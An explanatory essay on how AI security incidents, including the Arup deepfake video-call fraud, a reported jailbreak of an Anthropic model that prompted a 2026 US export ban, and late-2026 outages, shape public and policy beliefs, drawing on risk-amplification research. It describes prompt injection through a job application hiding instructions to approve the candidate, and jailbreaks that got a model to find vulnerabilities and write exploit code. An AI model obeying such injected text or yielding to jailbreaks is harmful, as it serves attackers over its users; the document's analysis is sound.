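# How AI security incidents shape lasting public and policymaker beliefs about AI

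## The steps from a single incident to a general belief

An AI incident is an event in which the use, misuse or failure of an AI system causes harm or nearly does. A security incident is one that someone causes deliberately, for instance by persuading a chatbot to break its rules or by using a synthetic face on a video call. Some drop out of the news within days. Journalists, executives and officials cite a few for years as proof of something about AI in general, and occasionally one helps to produce a law. People easily confuse three questions about any such case: what happened, what people concluded from it, and whether the evidence supported their conclusion.

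### The Arup fraud

In January 2024, a finance employee at the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, joined a video conference with what looked like the company's chief financial officer and other colleagues. Everyone else on the call was a deepfake, meaning synthetic audio, image or video that passes for a real person. The employee then sent about HK$200 million (US$25.6 million) to the criminals in 15 transfers. Police described the case within days and said the fraudsters had used video and audio from YouTube (Hong Kong Free Press, 2024). The South China Morning Post reported that police had never seen a fake video conference used in such a scheme before. Arup's name became public only in May, when the firm confirmed that it was the victim.

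People soon drew general lessons from the case. A South China Morning Post editorial urged the whole corporate world to heed police warnings about deepfakes. A year later, in the World Economic Forum interview *‘This happens more frequently than people realize’* (2025), Arup's chief information officer, Rob Greig, called the theft "technology-enhanced social engineering" and stressed that the criminals had compromised none of the firm's systems. He also said that people "have to start questioning what we see". By that summer, a World Economic Forum article (2025) had gone further, saying that a familiar face on video or a trusted voice could no longer provide reliable security. Barr (2025), a governor of the US Federal Reserve, cited Arup in *Deepfakes and the AI Arms Race in Bank Cybersecurity* before proposing updated guidance for banks and heavier penalties for fraud with generative AI.

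The theft proved that a deepfake can get past an employee who, according to Fortune (2024), had been suspicious at first, but it proved much less about live conversation. In the Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a written answer to a legislator in June 2024, the security secretary reported the police's belief that the conference was a recording. The employee and the fake executive never interacted. The fraudster ended the meeting on a pretext and sent further payment instructions by instant message. A recording cannot answer a question, and Hong Kong police advise people to test a suspicious caller by asking them to turn their head or through the conversation itself. In Barr's other example, a Ferrari executive exposed an imitation of his chief executive's voice by asking something that only the real man would know. These cases better support a narrower lesson than the Forum's, which is that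 a face on a screen is weak proof of identity until somebody tests it.

One theft also provides no base rate, which is how often an event happens relative to the number of occasions on which it could. Hong Kong police began separate statistics on deepfake fraud in 2023, and by the end of May 2024 they had recorded three cases, including Arup's. The legislator who asked the question had quoted a study that found a tenfold rise in a year. Both can be true, since ten times a very small number is still small. For scale, a legislator's question in the Hong Kong government's *LCQ9* of October 2025 cited 20,760 deception cases of every kind in the first half of that year. Police figures leave out cases that firms don't report, and Greig believes that such frauds are more common than people realise, so three is a minimum. The "twentyfold increase" in Barr's speech doesn't provide a base rate either,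 because it measures growth in attempts without indicating how many there were to begin with. It comes from a press release by Signicat, a company that sells identity checks.

### Who is at fault

In the Arup case, a criminal used deepfake software to deceive an employee, and the company's payment procedure let 15 transfers through. The software did what its users wanted, and nobody broke into an AI system. Press coverage often groups deepfake fraud with two other kinds of attack, in which the AI system itself fails.

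A jailbreak gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. The user is at fault, because they defeat a safeguard, usually by wrapping the forbidden request in extra text. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, separates universal jailbreaks, where the same added text works across many requests, from those that work for only one prompt or a few. A universal jailbreak supports a broader conclusion than a narrow one, because it means that a whole layer of protection has failed, not just that it has one gap.

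In a prompt injection attack, a third party hides instructions in material that a model will read, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score a job application containing hidden text that tells the model to approve the candidate. The recruiter has done nothing wrong and may never find out, and the applicant needs no access to the recruiter's system. The attack works because language models predict the next piece of text from all the text they are given, with no built-in boundary between an instruction and a document. Engineers learned to prevent a similar attack on databases, SQL injection, by keeping commands and data separate. David C doubts that anyone will ever fully prevent prompt injection,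 and recommends limiting what a model can do after it has read text from an untrusted source.

In practice, people use "prompt injection" inconsistently. The programmer Simon Willison, who coined the term, complained in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that many people now use it for a user tricking a chatbot directly, which Willison calls jailbreaking and treats as a separate problem. Careful analysts also mix the terms. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes jailbreaking as a practice that relies on prompt injection. A reader who sees "prompt injection" in a headline therefore cannot tell whether the user was the attacker or the victim, and the two cases call for quite different remedies.

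What appears to be at fault also depends on which systems a study counts. Hoffmann sorted cases from the AI Incident Database, a public archive built from press reports, and found that system failure (error, malfunction, bias) was the most prominent cause of harm. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, hand-coded 499 publicly reported incidents and found that most arose from how people used the system, and that most harmed someone other than the user. The two results are compatible because Hoffmann's cases include face recognition and driver assistance, whereas Li and colleagues kept only systems that generate text, images, audio or video. Both studies depend on what the press chooses to report, so neither measures how common each kind of harm actually is.

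### Incidents, demonstrations and announcements

In a demonstration, a researcher shows that some harm is possible under conditions where nobody suffers it. In a capability announcement, a developer describes what its own model can do. News reports cover both, often in the same words they use for incidents. Near misses are harder to classify, but they count as incidents if something stopped a harm that was about to happen in ordinary life. The call to the Ferrari executive therefore counts, while a laboratory attack on a car's autopilot does not.

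Record-keepers blur these distinctions as readily as reporters do. Hoffmann notes that most of the attacks on AI systems in the AI Incident Database took place in experiments and caused no real-world harm. *Fed Warns* (2025), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, counts press coverage of Barr's speech as an AI incident because the frauds under discussion had caused losses, although the speech itself only discussed them.

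In June 2026 an announcement and a demonstration led to a government emergency without a security incident. Anthropic, a US developer, says that its Claude Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. On June 9 it released Claude Fable 5, the same underlying model with much stronger safeguards, to the general public. Researchers at Amazon then found a way past the safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Fortune (2026) reported that the White House learned of the findings partly through a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. On June 12 the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no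 reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone. CNAS describes the ban as the first use of export-control powers to restrict an AI model.

The parties disagree about what the Amazon researchers had shown. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* called it a narrow potential jailbreak and said that nobody had told the company of any harmful result. Anthropic later reported that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, down to its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist whom Anthropic asked to review the Amazon report, wrote that the technique amounted to asking the model to fix some code. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes her describing the government's response as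 "way out of line" with the report. Tom's Hardware reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, claimed Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak before the controls were imposed. CNAS quotes the administration as crediting a "highly credible trusted partner".

Anthropic had a great deal to lose, and Moussouris saw the report at its invitation, so their account deserves some skepticism. Still, others can check the comparison with weaker models, and by Anthropic's account the directive contained no specific details of the danger. The government lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99 percent of cases. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the result as a fragile truce. Lifting the controls doesn't show how serious the danger was, because the government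 would have lifted them whether the filter had fixed a serious danger or the danger had always been minor.

The announcement probably explains why the demonstration had so much influence. An administration official told Axios that the government did not consider other models national security threats, although in Anthropic's tests those models could do what the Amazon researchers had made Fable 5 do. People believed that Fable 5's safeguard blocked capabilities the other models lacked, largely because Anthropic had told them so.

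### The chain and the evidence for each link

Between an event and a law there are several steps, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

| Step | What takes place | Evidence that would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Event | An AI system's use, misuse or failure does harm or nearly does | Police or court records, system logs, the victim's own account |
| Report | Journalists pick the event up and describe it | Counts of stories, set beside similar events that got none |
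| Risk judgement | People revise how likely or how bad they think such events are | Estimates from people who read the story and from others, chosen by lot, who did not |
| Generalisation | People extend the judgement to other systems or other uses | Changed answers about systems that had no part in the event |
| Settled opinion | The new view outlives the coverage | The same question, in the same words, put to the same people months later |
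| Policy attention | Officials take up the problem | Hearings, speeches and questions that name the event, compared with how often officials raised the matter before |
| Rule | A government adopts a binding requirement | The legal text, plus drafts and debates that reveal whether the event altered it |

The most common mistake is to treat evidence for one link as evidence for another. The Arup incident is well documented and was widely covered, and Barr's speech clearly shows policy attention, but none of this measures what the public thought. An editorial gives an editor's opinion, and the chief information officer of a firm that has just lost US$25 million is not representative of the public. Even a good poll taken the week after would establish only a risk judgement, not a general belief about AI, because people can become more afraid of fake video calls without thinking any worse of chatbots.

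Not every case passes through every step. The Fable 5 directive came three days after the model's release, following a private report and a phone call, before the public could have formed an opinion about the jailbreak. Officials drew their own general conclusions and issued a binding order. The Amazon report only partly fits what political scientists call a focusing event, a sudden, rare, harmful event that draws public and official attention at once, because it drew official attention without public attention or harm. Rules that follow an incident may also not result from it, if they had already been drafted. The last row of the table therefore lists drafts and debates as well as dates among the evidence needed.

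### What counts as lasting

Here, a belief is lasting if people still hold it months or years after coverage of the incident has ended. While coverage continues, a high level of worry may reflect only recent headlines. Barr cited Arup fifteen months after the theft, so the example was still in use, but the speech doesn't show whether the case changed Barr's mind or only illustrated a view Barr already held.

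An incident can also change people's opinion of AI without changing how much attention they give it, or the reverse. Opinion is how risky people say AI is, or whether they say they trust it, when asked. Attention is how often they think of the subject unprompted, or how high they rank it among other problems. After an incident, a legislator may ask more questions about deepfakes without changing their opinion of them, while a citizen may become permanently warier of video calls but never mention the subject again.

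In Hong Kong, attention to deepfakes persisted without a matching change in official opinion. One legislator asked the government about deepfake fraud in June 2024, and another asked about deepfakes in blackmail cases in July 2026. In *LCQ11*, the government's written reply to the second question, the technology secretary reported 2,143 blackmail cases between January 2025 and May 2026 but gave no figure for those that involved AI, because police keep none. The government called AI "merely one of the tools or means" of committing the offence. Two and a half years after the Arup theft, it was still reviewing whether existing laws had gaps.

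## How an incident becomes a news story

Most people hear about an AI incident from a newspaper, an official or a friend, each of which passes on only part of what they know. Drawing on research into hazards such as nuclear power and toxic waste, *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) tries to explain why events that experts rate as minor sometimes cause great alarm and expense, while well-documented dangers such as indoor radon or driving without a seat belt cause little. It uses the term "social amplification" for the process by which media, groups and institutions enlarge or shrink the perceived size of a risk.

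### Signals, stations and ripples

An event produces signals, or pieces of information about it. In one of the paper's examples, a factual message gives how much of a pollutant somebody emits each day. An inference adds that the emission threatens health, and an evaluation that it exceeds the permitted level. A phrase such as "big business" adds a cultural symbol. Kasperson and colleagues suspected that adding or deleting symbols may be the most powerful single way to change a message.

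Signals then pass through scientists, public agencies, the news media, activist groups, opinion leaders and circles of friends, which "The Social Amplification of Risk" calls amplification stations. Each station ignores most of what it receives, interprets the rest and sends out a new message, so it can alter a signal both when receiving it and when sending it on. The amount of information, how far people dispute it, how dramatic it is and what associations its words carry all affect the result. The paper proposes that a large volume of reports could raise concern whether or not they were accurate, and that public argument among experts could do the same, because people begin to doubt that anyone understands the hazard.

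People then judge the news using mental shortcuts and their own values, and political or social groups take sides over it. People also read the event as a sign of what is to come (its signal value), and they may start to avoid a place or product they now associate with danger.

These responses have secondary effects, such as lost sales, new rules, higher insurance costs and distrust of related technologies. Other people react to those effects in turn, and the paper compares the spread to ripples from a stone dropped in a pond. According to the paper, the radiation released at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 would probably kill nobody, yet the accident brought stricter regulation, more public opposition and reduced operation of reactors worldwide. In another example, Switzerland recalled 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination. Rival French cheesemakers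 celebrated at first, but worldwide consumption of the cheese, from every producer, then fell by more than 25 percent.

The main objection to the framework is that it can describe any outcome after the fact. A researcher can say the stations amplified the risk if alarm follows an event, and attenuated it if none does. The paper lists many influences but doesn't say how much each one matters or which has more effect when they conflict, so nobody could have used it to forecast the reaction to a new event. Kasperson and colleagues conceded much of this in advance, calling their work a "fledgling conceptual framework" and leaving its power to predict to "the test of time".

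In its defence, the paper offers a framework from which others could build a theory. Psychologists, anthropologists and technical risk analysts had each treated their own explanation as a rival to the others, and the framework shows how the explanations could fit together. Researchers can also test parts of it separately. The paper cites, for instance, a study by Combs and Slovic which found that people's estimates of the main causes of death were related to how much newspapers covered each cause. Such studies can support parts of the framework, but they don't make the whole an explanation of any particular case. It works better as a checklist for asking who passed the story on and what they added or left out.

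"The Social Amplification of Risk" also makes a claim that is harder to accept, that there is no such thing as "true" risk and socially "distorted" risk. If that were right, nobody could ask whether the public's conclusion about an incident was warranted. But the paper sets out to explain why risks that experts rate as small cause large reactions, so it already uses expert estimates as a baseline. Some of the facts that news outlets and others pass on or drop are also true or false regardless of how people react to them.

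### How the Arup story changed

The Arup case reached the press through the Hong Kong police, who received the report on January 29, 2024 and briefed journalists the following Sunday without naming the company. Police said they were highlighting the case because it was the first of its kind in the city and involved a large sum, according to *Everyone looked real*, Kong's South China Morning Post story on the briefing. The theft therefore became news because it was unusual, which makes it a poor guide to ordinary fraud. Baron Chan, the officer in charge of the briefing, also gave reporters a memorable line: "everyone you see is fake". Deepfakes were already in the news, and Kong noted that fake explicit images of Taylor Swift had spread online the month before.

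Chan also told reporters at the time that the call was a recording. The Standard's *HK's first deepfake video conference scam involving HK$200 million* reported that the employee recalled the supposed finance chief spending most of the call giving instructions about transfers. People following the case in its first weeks could therefore have known how limited the deception was.

The second wave of coverage came on May 17, with Arup's confirmation. Magramo, reporting for CNN, quoted a spokesperson who wouldn't give details while the investigation continued. The company also declined to confirm the reported financial loss, according to *Engineer Arup Is Identified as Deepfake Phishing Scheme Victim* in the construction trade publication ENR.

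That loss has since become the best-known fact about the case. The first agency report gave it as US$26 million, the South China Morning Post as US$25.6 million, ENR as about $25.4 million and CNN as $25 million. These are all conversions of a single round number, the HK$200 million that police announced, rather than separate estimates. Kasperson and colleagues noted that people tend to believe a factual statement more when they hear it repeatedly, especially from different sources. Here the outlets all relied on the same source, so the number of them that printed the figure does not make it more reliable. There is no particular reason to doubt the police figure, which the government repeated to legislators in June.

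Later versions lost other details. When the World Economic Forum introduced its interview with Arup's Rob Greig, it described "a seemingly routine transfer of millions of company dollars" after a video call with senior management. Police had described a secret transaction with payments into five bank accounts, and Fortune had reported that a week passed between the first contact and the company's own inquiries. The Forum's introduction also left out that the call was a recording. In the interview, Greig said he had tried to make a live deepfake of himself with open-source software, which took about 45 minutes and wasn't particularly convincing. A reader who didn't know about the recording could easily imagine that the Hong Kong meeting had live impersonators too.

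These cuts all narrow the story to a face on a screen and $25 million, though nothing suggests that anyone meant to mislead. With the details restored, the theft resembles an old kind of payment fraud, in which a supposed boss demands secrecy and sends further orders by message. Greig made this point too, saying that people have always tried to deceive each other for gain.

A second case gives some idea of how much the size of the loss mattered. On May 20, three days after Arup identified itself, a fraudster posing as a finance chief invited an employee of a multinational trading company in Hong Kong to a video conference. The Hong Kong government reported that the fraudster probably played altered footage during the nearly 30-minute meeting, and that the employee was told to send nearly HK$4 million. The method was almost the same as in the Arup case, but the sum was about a fiftieth of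 the HK$200 million that Arup lost. A police insider told the South China Morning Post that the two thefts, which together cost HK$204 million, partly explained why losses from online fraud had risen in the first five months of 2024 although the number of reports had barely changed (13,097, against 12,984 a year earlier).

### The outages of November 2026

Deepfake software was part of the Arup theft. In November 2026, people suspected AI in a series of failures where the evidence for its involvement was much weaker. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, collects the organisations' explanations.

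| Date | Organisation | What failed | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 11 | Microsoft | Email, Teams and other workplace tools, worldwide | A "latent defect" in a network fix that it began installing in the summer |
| November 13 | Federal Aviation Administration | Flights across the US, for more than four hours | A malfunction in its network |
| November 16 | JPMorgan Chase | Payments | A software bug that affected internal hardware |
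| November 17 | Apple | Apple Music, the App Store and AppleCare | An internal update |
| November 17 | Marriott | Sign-ins on its website and app | A technical issue |
| November 17 | National Security Agency (NSA) | An internal network for classified messages | Scheduled maintenance |

The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the failures were connected or that a cyberattack had caused any of them. Microsoft said its outage did not stem from "AI / agents". The day after the last three failures, The Week published *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* (Mathis, 2026), with a subheading about panic buying. The headline calls the outages AI-driven and leaves open only whether they will continue, so anyone who reads no further is likely to assume that AI caused them.

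In one case, the connection to AI was indirect. In October, organisations hurried to install fixes for serious flaws that AI tools had helped find in PHP, a programming language behind many of the world's websites. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, told Fox News that some systems did not "come back up" after the fixes and that this was what had happened at the NSA. Barmann (2026), in *Why AI Is Likely to Lead, Indirectly, to More Tech Outages*, expects the pattern to recur as AI agents find more weaknesses. If that is right, the outages are a side effect of AI being good at finding flaws, not evidence that AI systems are failing or attacking anyone.

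This explanation doesn't obviously apply to the other five failures. Microsoft began installing its faulty fix in the summer, before the PHP alert. It hasn't said what the fix was for, so an indirect link to AI is possible, and Microsoft has reasons to deny one because it sells an AI assistant. But nobody has produced evidence of a link. Based on the published explanations, only one of the six outages could loosely be called "AI-driven."

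The first version of the Associated Press report, by Grantham-Philips and colleagues, appeared on November 19 and opened with failures affecting email, banking and flights. A version from November 29 added to the opening a cyberattack on an unclassified CIA system, which an anonymous source had since described to the AP. The report distinguished the breach from the outages further down, but its first paragraph listed the attack alongside failures that officials said no attacker had caused.

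Kasperson and colleagues proposed that heavy coverage brings out fears that people already have, and the reaction to the outages in November 2026 fits that idea. The Associated Press found conspiracy theories and jokes on social media. It also quoted Jake Smith, who makes videos about politics and thought the outages had shown people how much of their lives they had handed over to systems "we still, at this point, don't fully understand". But none of these reports measured how many people blamed AI.

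### What a count of news stories measures

Researchers often count incidents to look beyond single cases, and the largest counts come from the news. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, a February 2026 working paper from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, sorts the entries in the organisation's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor into 14 clusters by theme. It tracks how press coverage shifts between subjects such as synthetic media, cyberattacks, child safety, privacy and health. Some themes make up a growing share of the coverage, some a shrinking share, and others come and go.

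These patterns describe each theme's share of reports, which can fall even when the number of reports on that theme rises. If privacy accounts for 20 of 100 reports one year and 30 of 300 the next, the number of privacy reports has risen by half, but privacy's share has fallen from 20 to 10 percent. A theme's share may have declined only because reports about deepfakes grew faster.

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains how the entries come about:

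1. A commercial service, Event Registry, processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an event.
2. The monitor collects the events that involve AI, about 1,000 a day.
3. A small language model discards the events that seem irrelevant. A larger one sorts the rest into incidents, where harm occurred, and hazards, where it plausibly could.
4. The models then sort the individual articles in the same way, and if they disagree with the event's label, the most common answer among the articles replaces it.
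5. Another model writes a title and summary from three of the articles, and a comparison with the ten most similar existing entries is supposed to catch duplicates.

The OECD does not check whether the underlying reports are accurate. It gives the number of new entries per day as around 10 in one place and 30 in another.

A harm that no journalist reports cannot enter the monitor, so selection begins before any of this software runs. Reporters favour rare and dramatic events, as did the police in the Arup case. The total also depends on how much journalists write about AI. In early December 2026 the OECD listed about 19,660 entries and observed that incidents seemed to be getting more media attention but had fallen as a share of all AI news. Much of the growth in the count may therefore reflect growth in AI journalism.

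Language affects selection too. The editors of the AI Incident Database point out that many scams imitate someone or something familiar locally, so reports in languages other than English are important to the record. A collection that relies on the English-language press will undercount these scams even when local newspapers cover them well.

Incident counts also depend on what is treated as one incident. The monitor adds articles to an event for four days, and the OECD warns that it is likely to treat later ones as a separate event. Arup's name came out more than three months after the police briefing, so a theft with the same timetable today could easily produce two entries. Some entries aren't single events. The OECD's *Dramatic Surge in Deepfake AI Harms in 2025* (2025) is an article about a whole year's deepfakes, logged as one item. The OECD's *Global Surge in AI-Driven Fraud and Deepfake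 Scams* (2026) combines $893 million in American losses with £1.28 billion of fraud in Britain, and some of those crimes may have entries of their own. The AI Incident Database has the opposite problem with Quantum AI, an investment fraud that began around 2020 and has spread across many countries but has only one incident number.

These choices greatly affect the totals. According to the Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*, the OECD's monitor was adding about 330 entries a month in 2025. TechRound (2026) reported that the AI Incident Database logged 346 in all of that year. Both projects drew on public reports about AI, but the OECD's monitor grew more than ten times as fast.

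Deepfakes account for 179 of the 346 cases in the smaller collection. Time reported in January 2026 that since 2023, incidents linked to deepfake video had outnumbered those involving autonomous vehicles, facial recognition and content moderation combined. The database's editors caution that deepfake scams are prominent in their records because they are prominent in the press. Journalists also use the database, which is built from news reports, as a source. In February 2026, a Guardian article took up the editors' earlier analysis, which had described deepfake fraud as a default business model. TechRound's figures came from the news site Cybernews, which had gone through the database's entries. The OECD's software could in turn collect such articles as new events.

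Police records are one way to check this picture, at least in a single city. The OECD's "global surge" entry is dated July 12, 2026. The Hong Kong Legislative Council's *Work Related to Safeguarding Information Security* (2026), a government briefing paper that legislators were due to discuss the next day, reports that police recorded 11,565 technology crimes between January and May, none of them a deepfake scam. Deepfakes may still have been a threat, since they were involved in the city's largest single fraud in the first nine months of 2025, worth HK$145 million, according to The Standard's *HK police upgrade Scameter app with AI engine scam rankings*. Police records also miss victims who never realise that a voice was synthetic. Legally requiring companies to report incidents would produce a count that doesn't depend on editors' choices, but it would miss those victims too.

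## Why some incidents are read as signs of worse to come

People who hear about an incident judge its signal value, which is how much it reveals about future danger, apart from the harm it did. Psychologists developed the idea by studying hazards such as nuclear power and pesticides. It may help explain why an AI incident that hurt nobody can alarm people more than one that caused harm.

### Dread and the unknown

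The idea comes from the psychometric paradigm, a research tradition in which volunteers score many hazards on several numerical scales. The scales might cover whether people choose to run the risk, whether they can control it, how new it is, or whether it could kill many people at once. Researchers average the volunteers' scores for each hazard on each scale, then look for scales that rise and fall together. Hazards that people dread, for instance, also tend to score high for potential catastrophe, so one combined score, or factor, can replace both scales with little loss of information.

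Slovic (1987), in *Perception of risk*, found that ratings of 81 hazards, which did not include AI, on 18 scales reduced mainly to two factors. "Dread risk" combines dread with lack of control, fatal consequences, the potential for catastrophe and an unfair division of risks and benefits. "Unknown risk" is high for new hazards that people can't observe, that scientists understand poorly and that cause delayed harm. Bicycles and power mowers scored low on both factors. Handguns scored high on dread risk but low on unknown risk, and microwave ovens scored the opposite. Nuclear reactor accidents and radioactive waste scored high on both, and genetic engineering, then a young technology, scored near the top for unknown risk.

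Of the two factors, dread mattered more to the policies people wanted. The higher a hazard scored on dread, the riskier people thought it was and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. Experts' risk ratings mostly followed expected annual deaths. In Slovic's view, lay people lacked some of the facts but considered things that a death count omits, such as whether those at risk had any choice.

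Each hazard's position is an average over many raters, so it may hide complete disagreement among them. The volunteers were also filling in a questionnaire, which is very different from reacting to an accident the day after it happens.

### Small accidents in unfamiliar systems

Slovic argued that a train wreck may kill many people and cause little disturbance beyond their families and friends, because it happens in a familiar system that people understand. A small accident at a nuclear reactor or a genetics laboratory can have enormous social consequences if people see it as a sign of worse to come, as they did with Three Mile Island. People learn almost nothing new about railways from the wreck, but the small accident may be their first evidence that experts have misjudged the technology.

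A strong reaction can therefore be partly reasonable. If a familiar machine has failed 10 times in 1,000 uses, one more failure raises its estimated failure rate from 1 percent to about 1.1 percent. If a new machine works the first 10 times and then fails, its observed failure rate jumps from zero to about 9 percent. The estimate for the new machine should move much further, but it is based on only 11 uses and could still be badly wrong.

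Slovic concluded that preventing high-signal accidents may deserve more money than an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would justify. I'm wary of that as a general rule, because it treats public alarm as a harm to prevent even when the alarm is mistaken, and better information might be cheaper.

### A test on 108 events

Burns, Slovic and colleagues (1993), in *Incorporating Structural Models Into Research on the Social Amplification of Risk*, checked the argument against 108 events, nearly all in North America between 1976 and 1987. They chose them from the New York Times index to cover many kinds of hazard, from vaccines to plane crashes, and gathered four kinds of data:

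- Three scientists rated how many people each event exposed and harmed, how large an area it affected and how much property it damaged.
- A news database supplied the number of follow-up stories and how long they continued.
- University of Oregon students read a very short version of each story. They rated the risk to others from similar events, how badly the event implied that those in charge were managing such risks, and how far they themselves would worry or act.
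- Twelve specialists in fields such as law and journalism judged the political and economic impact.

The researchers then fitted a structural model, a set of equations that estimates the strength of each link in a proposed causal chain. Public response had the strongest direct link to an event's impact on society, at 0.50, so an event one standard deviation higher on public response tended to be half a standard deviation higher on impact. The figure for media coverage was 0.32.

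Three things directly affected public response: the scale of the event (how many people and how large an area it exposed to harm), perceived incompetence among those in charge, and perceived future risk. Scale had the largest effect, with incompetence close behind. The numbers of dead and injured had no detectable direct effect. Students' willingness to act, rated from 0 to 8, was 1.15 after a collision between a van and a pickup truck that killed five people, and 5.08 after a report of a cancer-causing pesticide in flour and pancake mix. The pesticide story also ranked among the worst for perceived incompetence, while a manufacturer's voluntary recall of candy bars contaminated with salmonella ranked among the best.

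In the model, scale also affects society through other variables. Greater scale increases coverage (0.35 × 0.32), provokes the public directly (0.44 × 0.50) and makes people expect more such events, which provokes them further (0.66 × 0.24 × 0.50). These effects total 0.41.

The study is better evidence that casualty numbers predict reactions poorly than that perceived incompetence causes them. The same students rated both incompetence and their own response, so an alarming story could raise both scores. The casualty ratings came from other people, so their link to the students' responses could not be inflated in this way. Casualties also varied little, averaging 1.71 on a nine-point scale, so there were few deadly events from which to detect an effect. And people who are already upset may look for someone to blame, so their reactions could lead them to perceive incompetence.

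Burns and colleagues acknowledged other limits. Students may differ from the general public, people may not act on their intentions, and the events were not a random sample. The study also could not test whether news coverage changes perceptions, because the questionnaire may have been the only report students saw of many events. A second round with new students and new specialists supported the same broad conclusions, although many individual estimates changed.

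The 1982 Tylenol poisonings, another example from Burns and colleagues, are closer to an AI security incident because a criminal caused them. Somebody put cyanide in capsules of the painkiller, and seven people died. According to an estimate that Burns and colleagues cite, shareholders of the manufacturer, Johnson & Johnson, lost $2.11 billion, and shareholders of other drug companies lost about $4.06 billion. Incompetence doesn't explain the second figure well, since nobody had tampered with those companies' products. The number of people who might have been exposed explains it better, because anyone with a bottle at home could imagine being the next victim.

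### Where jailbreaks, injections and deepfakes fall

Two recent surveys help place AI attacks in this scheme, although neither was designed to. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts on 71 short scenarios, ranging from AI creating many jobs to AI considering humans a threat. Each person rated a random 15 for likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value.

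On average, the experts thought the scenarios were more likely than the public did, but less risky and more beneficial. This suggests that "risk" meant more to these raters than the chance of something happening, which fits Slovic's account. The experts also gave risk less weight relative to benefit when judging overall value. The two groups judged the criminal use of AI similarly but differed over AI deciding legal cases or making political decisions. A deepfake fraud may therefore divide experts and the public less than a court's use of AI would, though rating a one-line scenario is different from reacting to news.

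Li, Bickersteth and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University (2026) surveyed 960 people in the United States for *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*. Participants imagined using a fictional chatbot, for example to find nut-free recipes. The 24 scenarios illustrated 12 types of failure from the group's earlier classification of public incidents. Participants widely recognised failures that show up in the output, such as invented facts, but often missed those that begin with developers' decisions, such as how they collect and use data. The researchers did not treat vulnerability to adversarial prompting as a separate type because it overlapped with malicious use and failed safeguards, so the survey does not directly measure how people view jailbreaks.

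The placements that follow are inferences from these studies, and no survey described here has tested them.

Deepfake fraud probably has high signal value because almost anyone can receive a fake call, and a good fake is hard to detect. But fraud is an old crime, and the criminal is the obvious person to blame, so it gives people less reason to think that AI developers are incompetent. If so, its signal value should fall as people come to see it as ordinary fraud, as they did with scam emails.

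A jailbreak may expose few people to harm, but the developer trained the model to refuse and it didn't, and anyone can read the output. That looks like mismanagement, which Burns and colleagues found was nearly as influential as scale. The Fable 5 directive is consistent with this, since officials acted on a reported bypass with no known victims, although Anthropic's own claims about the model had already given them an idea of what to fear.

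Prompt injection is the hardest to place. It has nearly all the traits in Slovic's second factor: it is new, the victim may never notice it, and Britain's cybersecurity agency has published doubts that anyone will fully prevent it. Yet its cause lies in the design of language models, and the Carnegie Mellon results suggest that people tend to miss such causes. So I expect prompt injection to alarm specialists far more than the public until an attack produces an identifiable victim, and then to alarm the public quickly.

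### The cryptography announcement of December 2026

When an event has no victims, any reaction to it must be a reaction to what people think it reveals. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that researchers testing unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the mathematics and "have always existed", so the discovery changed only what people knew. The companies named no algorithm and withheld their methods. They also moved up their own switch to post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, from several years away to the first half of 2027.

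The statement ended a confusing week, which Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) reconstructed for Axios in *The world is not ending*. The bitcoin prices below come from CBS News' *Bitcoin is tanking amid rising quantum computing risks. Here's why*, Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls 13% to lowest since August 2024 after NSA quantum warning* (2026) and The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026).

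| Date | Announcement | Bitcoin |
|---|---|---|
| November 30 | Anthropic reports a theoretical attack on some of the newer, quantum-resistant encryption. Outside cryptographers call it impractical | |
| December 2 | The NSA urges a faster switch and warns of a "significant threat". In a separate statement with two other US bodies, it sees no "immediate and widespread threat" | Above $59,000 |
| December 3 | Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirms the discovery but sees no immediate threat | Low of $50,926 |
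| December 5 | Anthropic and OpenAI confirm that the NSA was referring to their findings | About $43,300, briefly $44,700, then $43,200 |

James Butterfill of the investment firm CoinShares attributed the December 3 selling "in significant part" to fears about cryptographic security. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a report that four bitcoin wallets, untouched since the network's first year, each moved 50 bitcoins to a more secure type of address that day. Cybersecurity stocks rose. Two of the headlines above mention quantum computing, although the news was about weaknesses that AI companies had found. The NSA had encouraged the confusion by mentioning both threats in the same passage. These reactions came from investors and bitcoin owners, and none of the reports measured wider public opinion.

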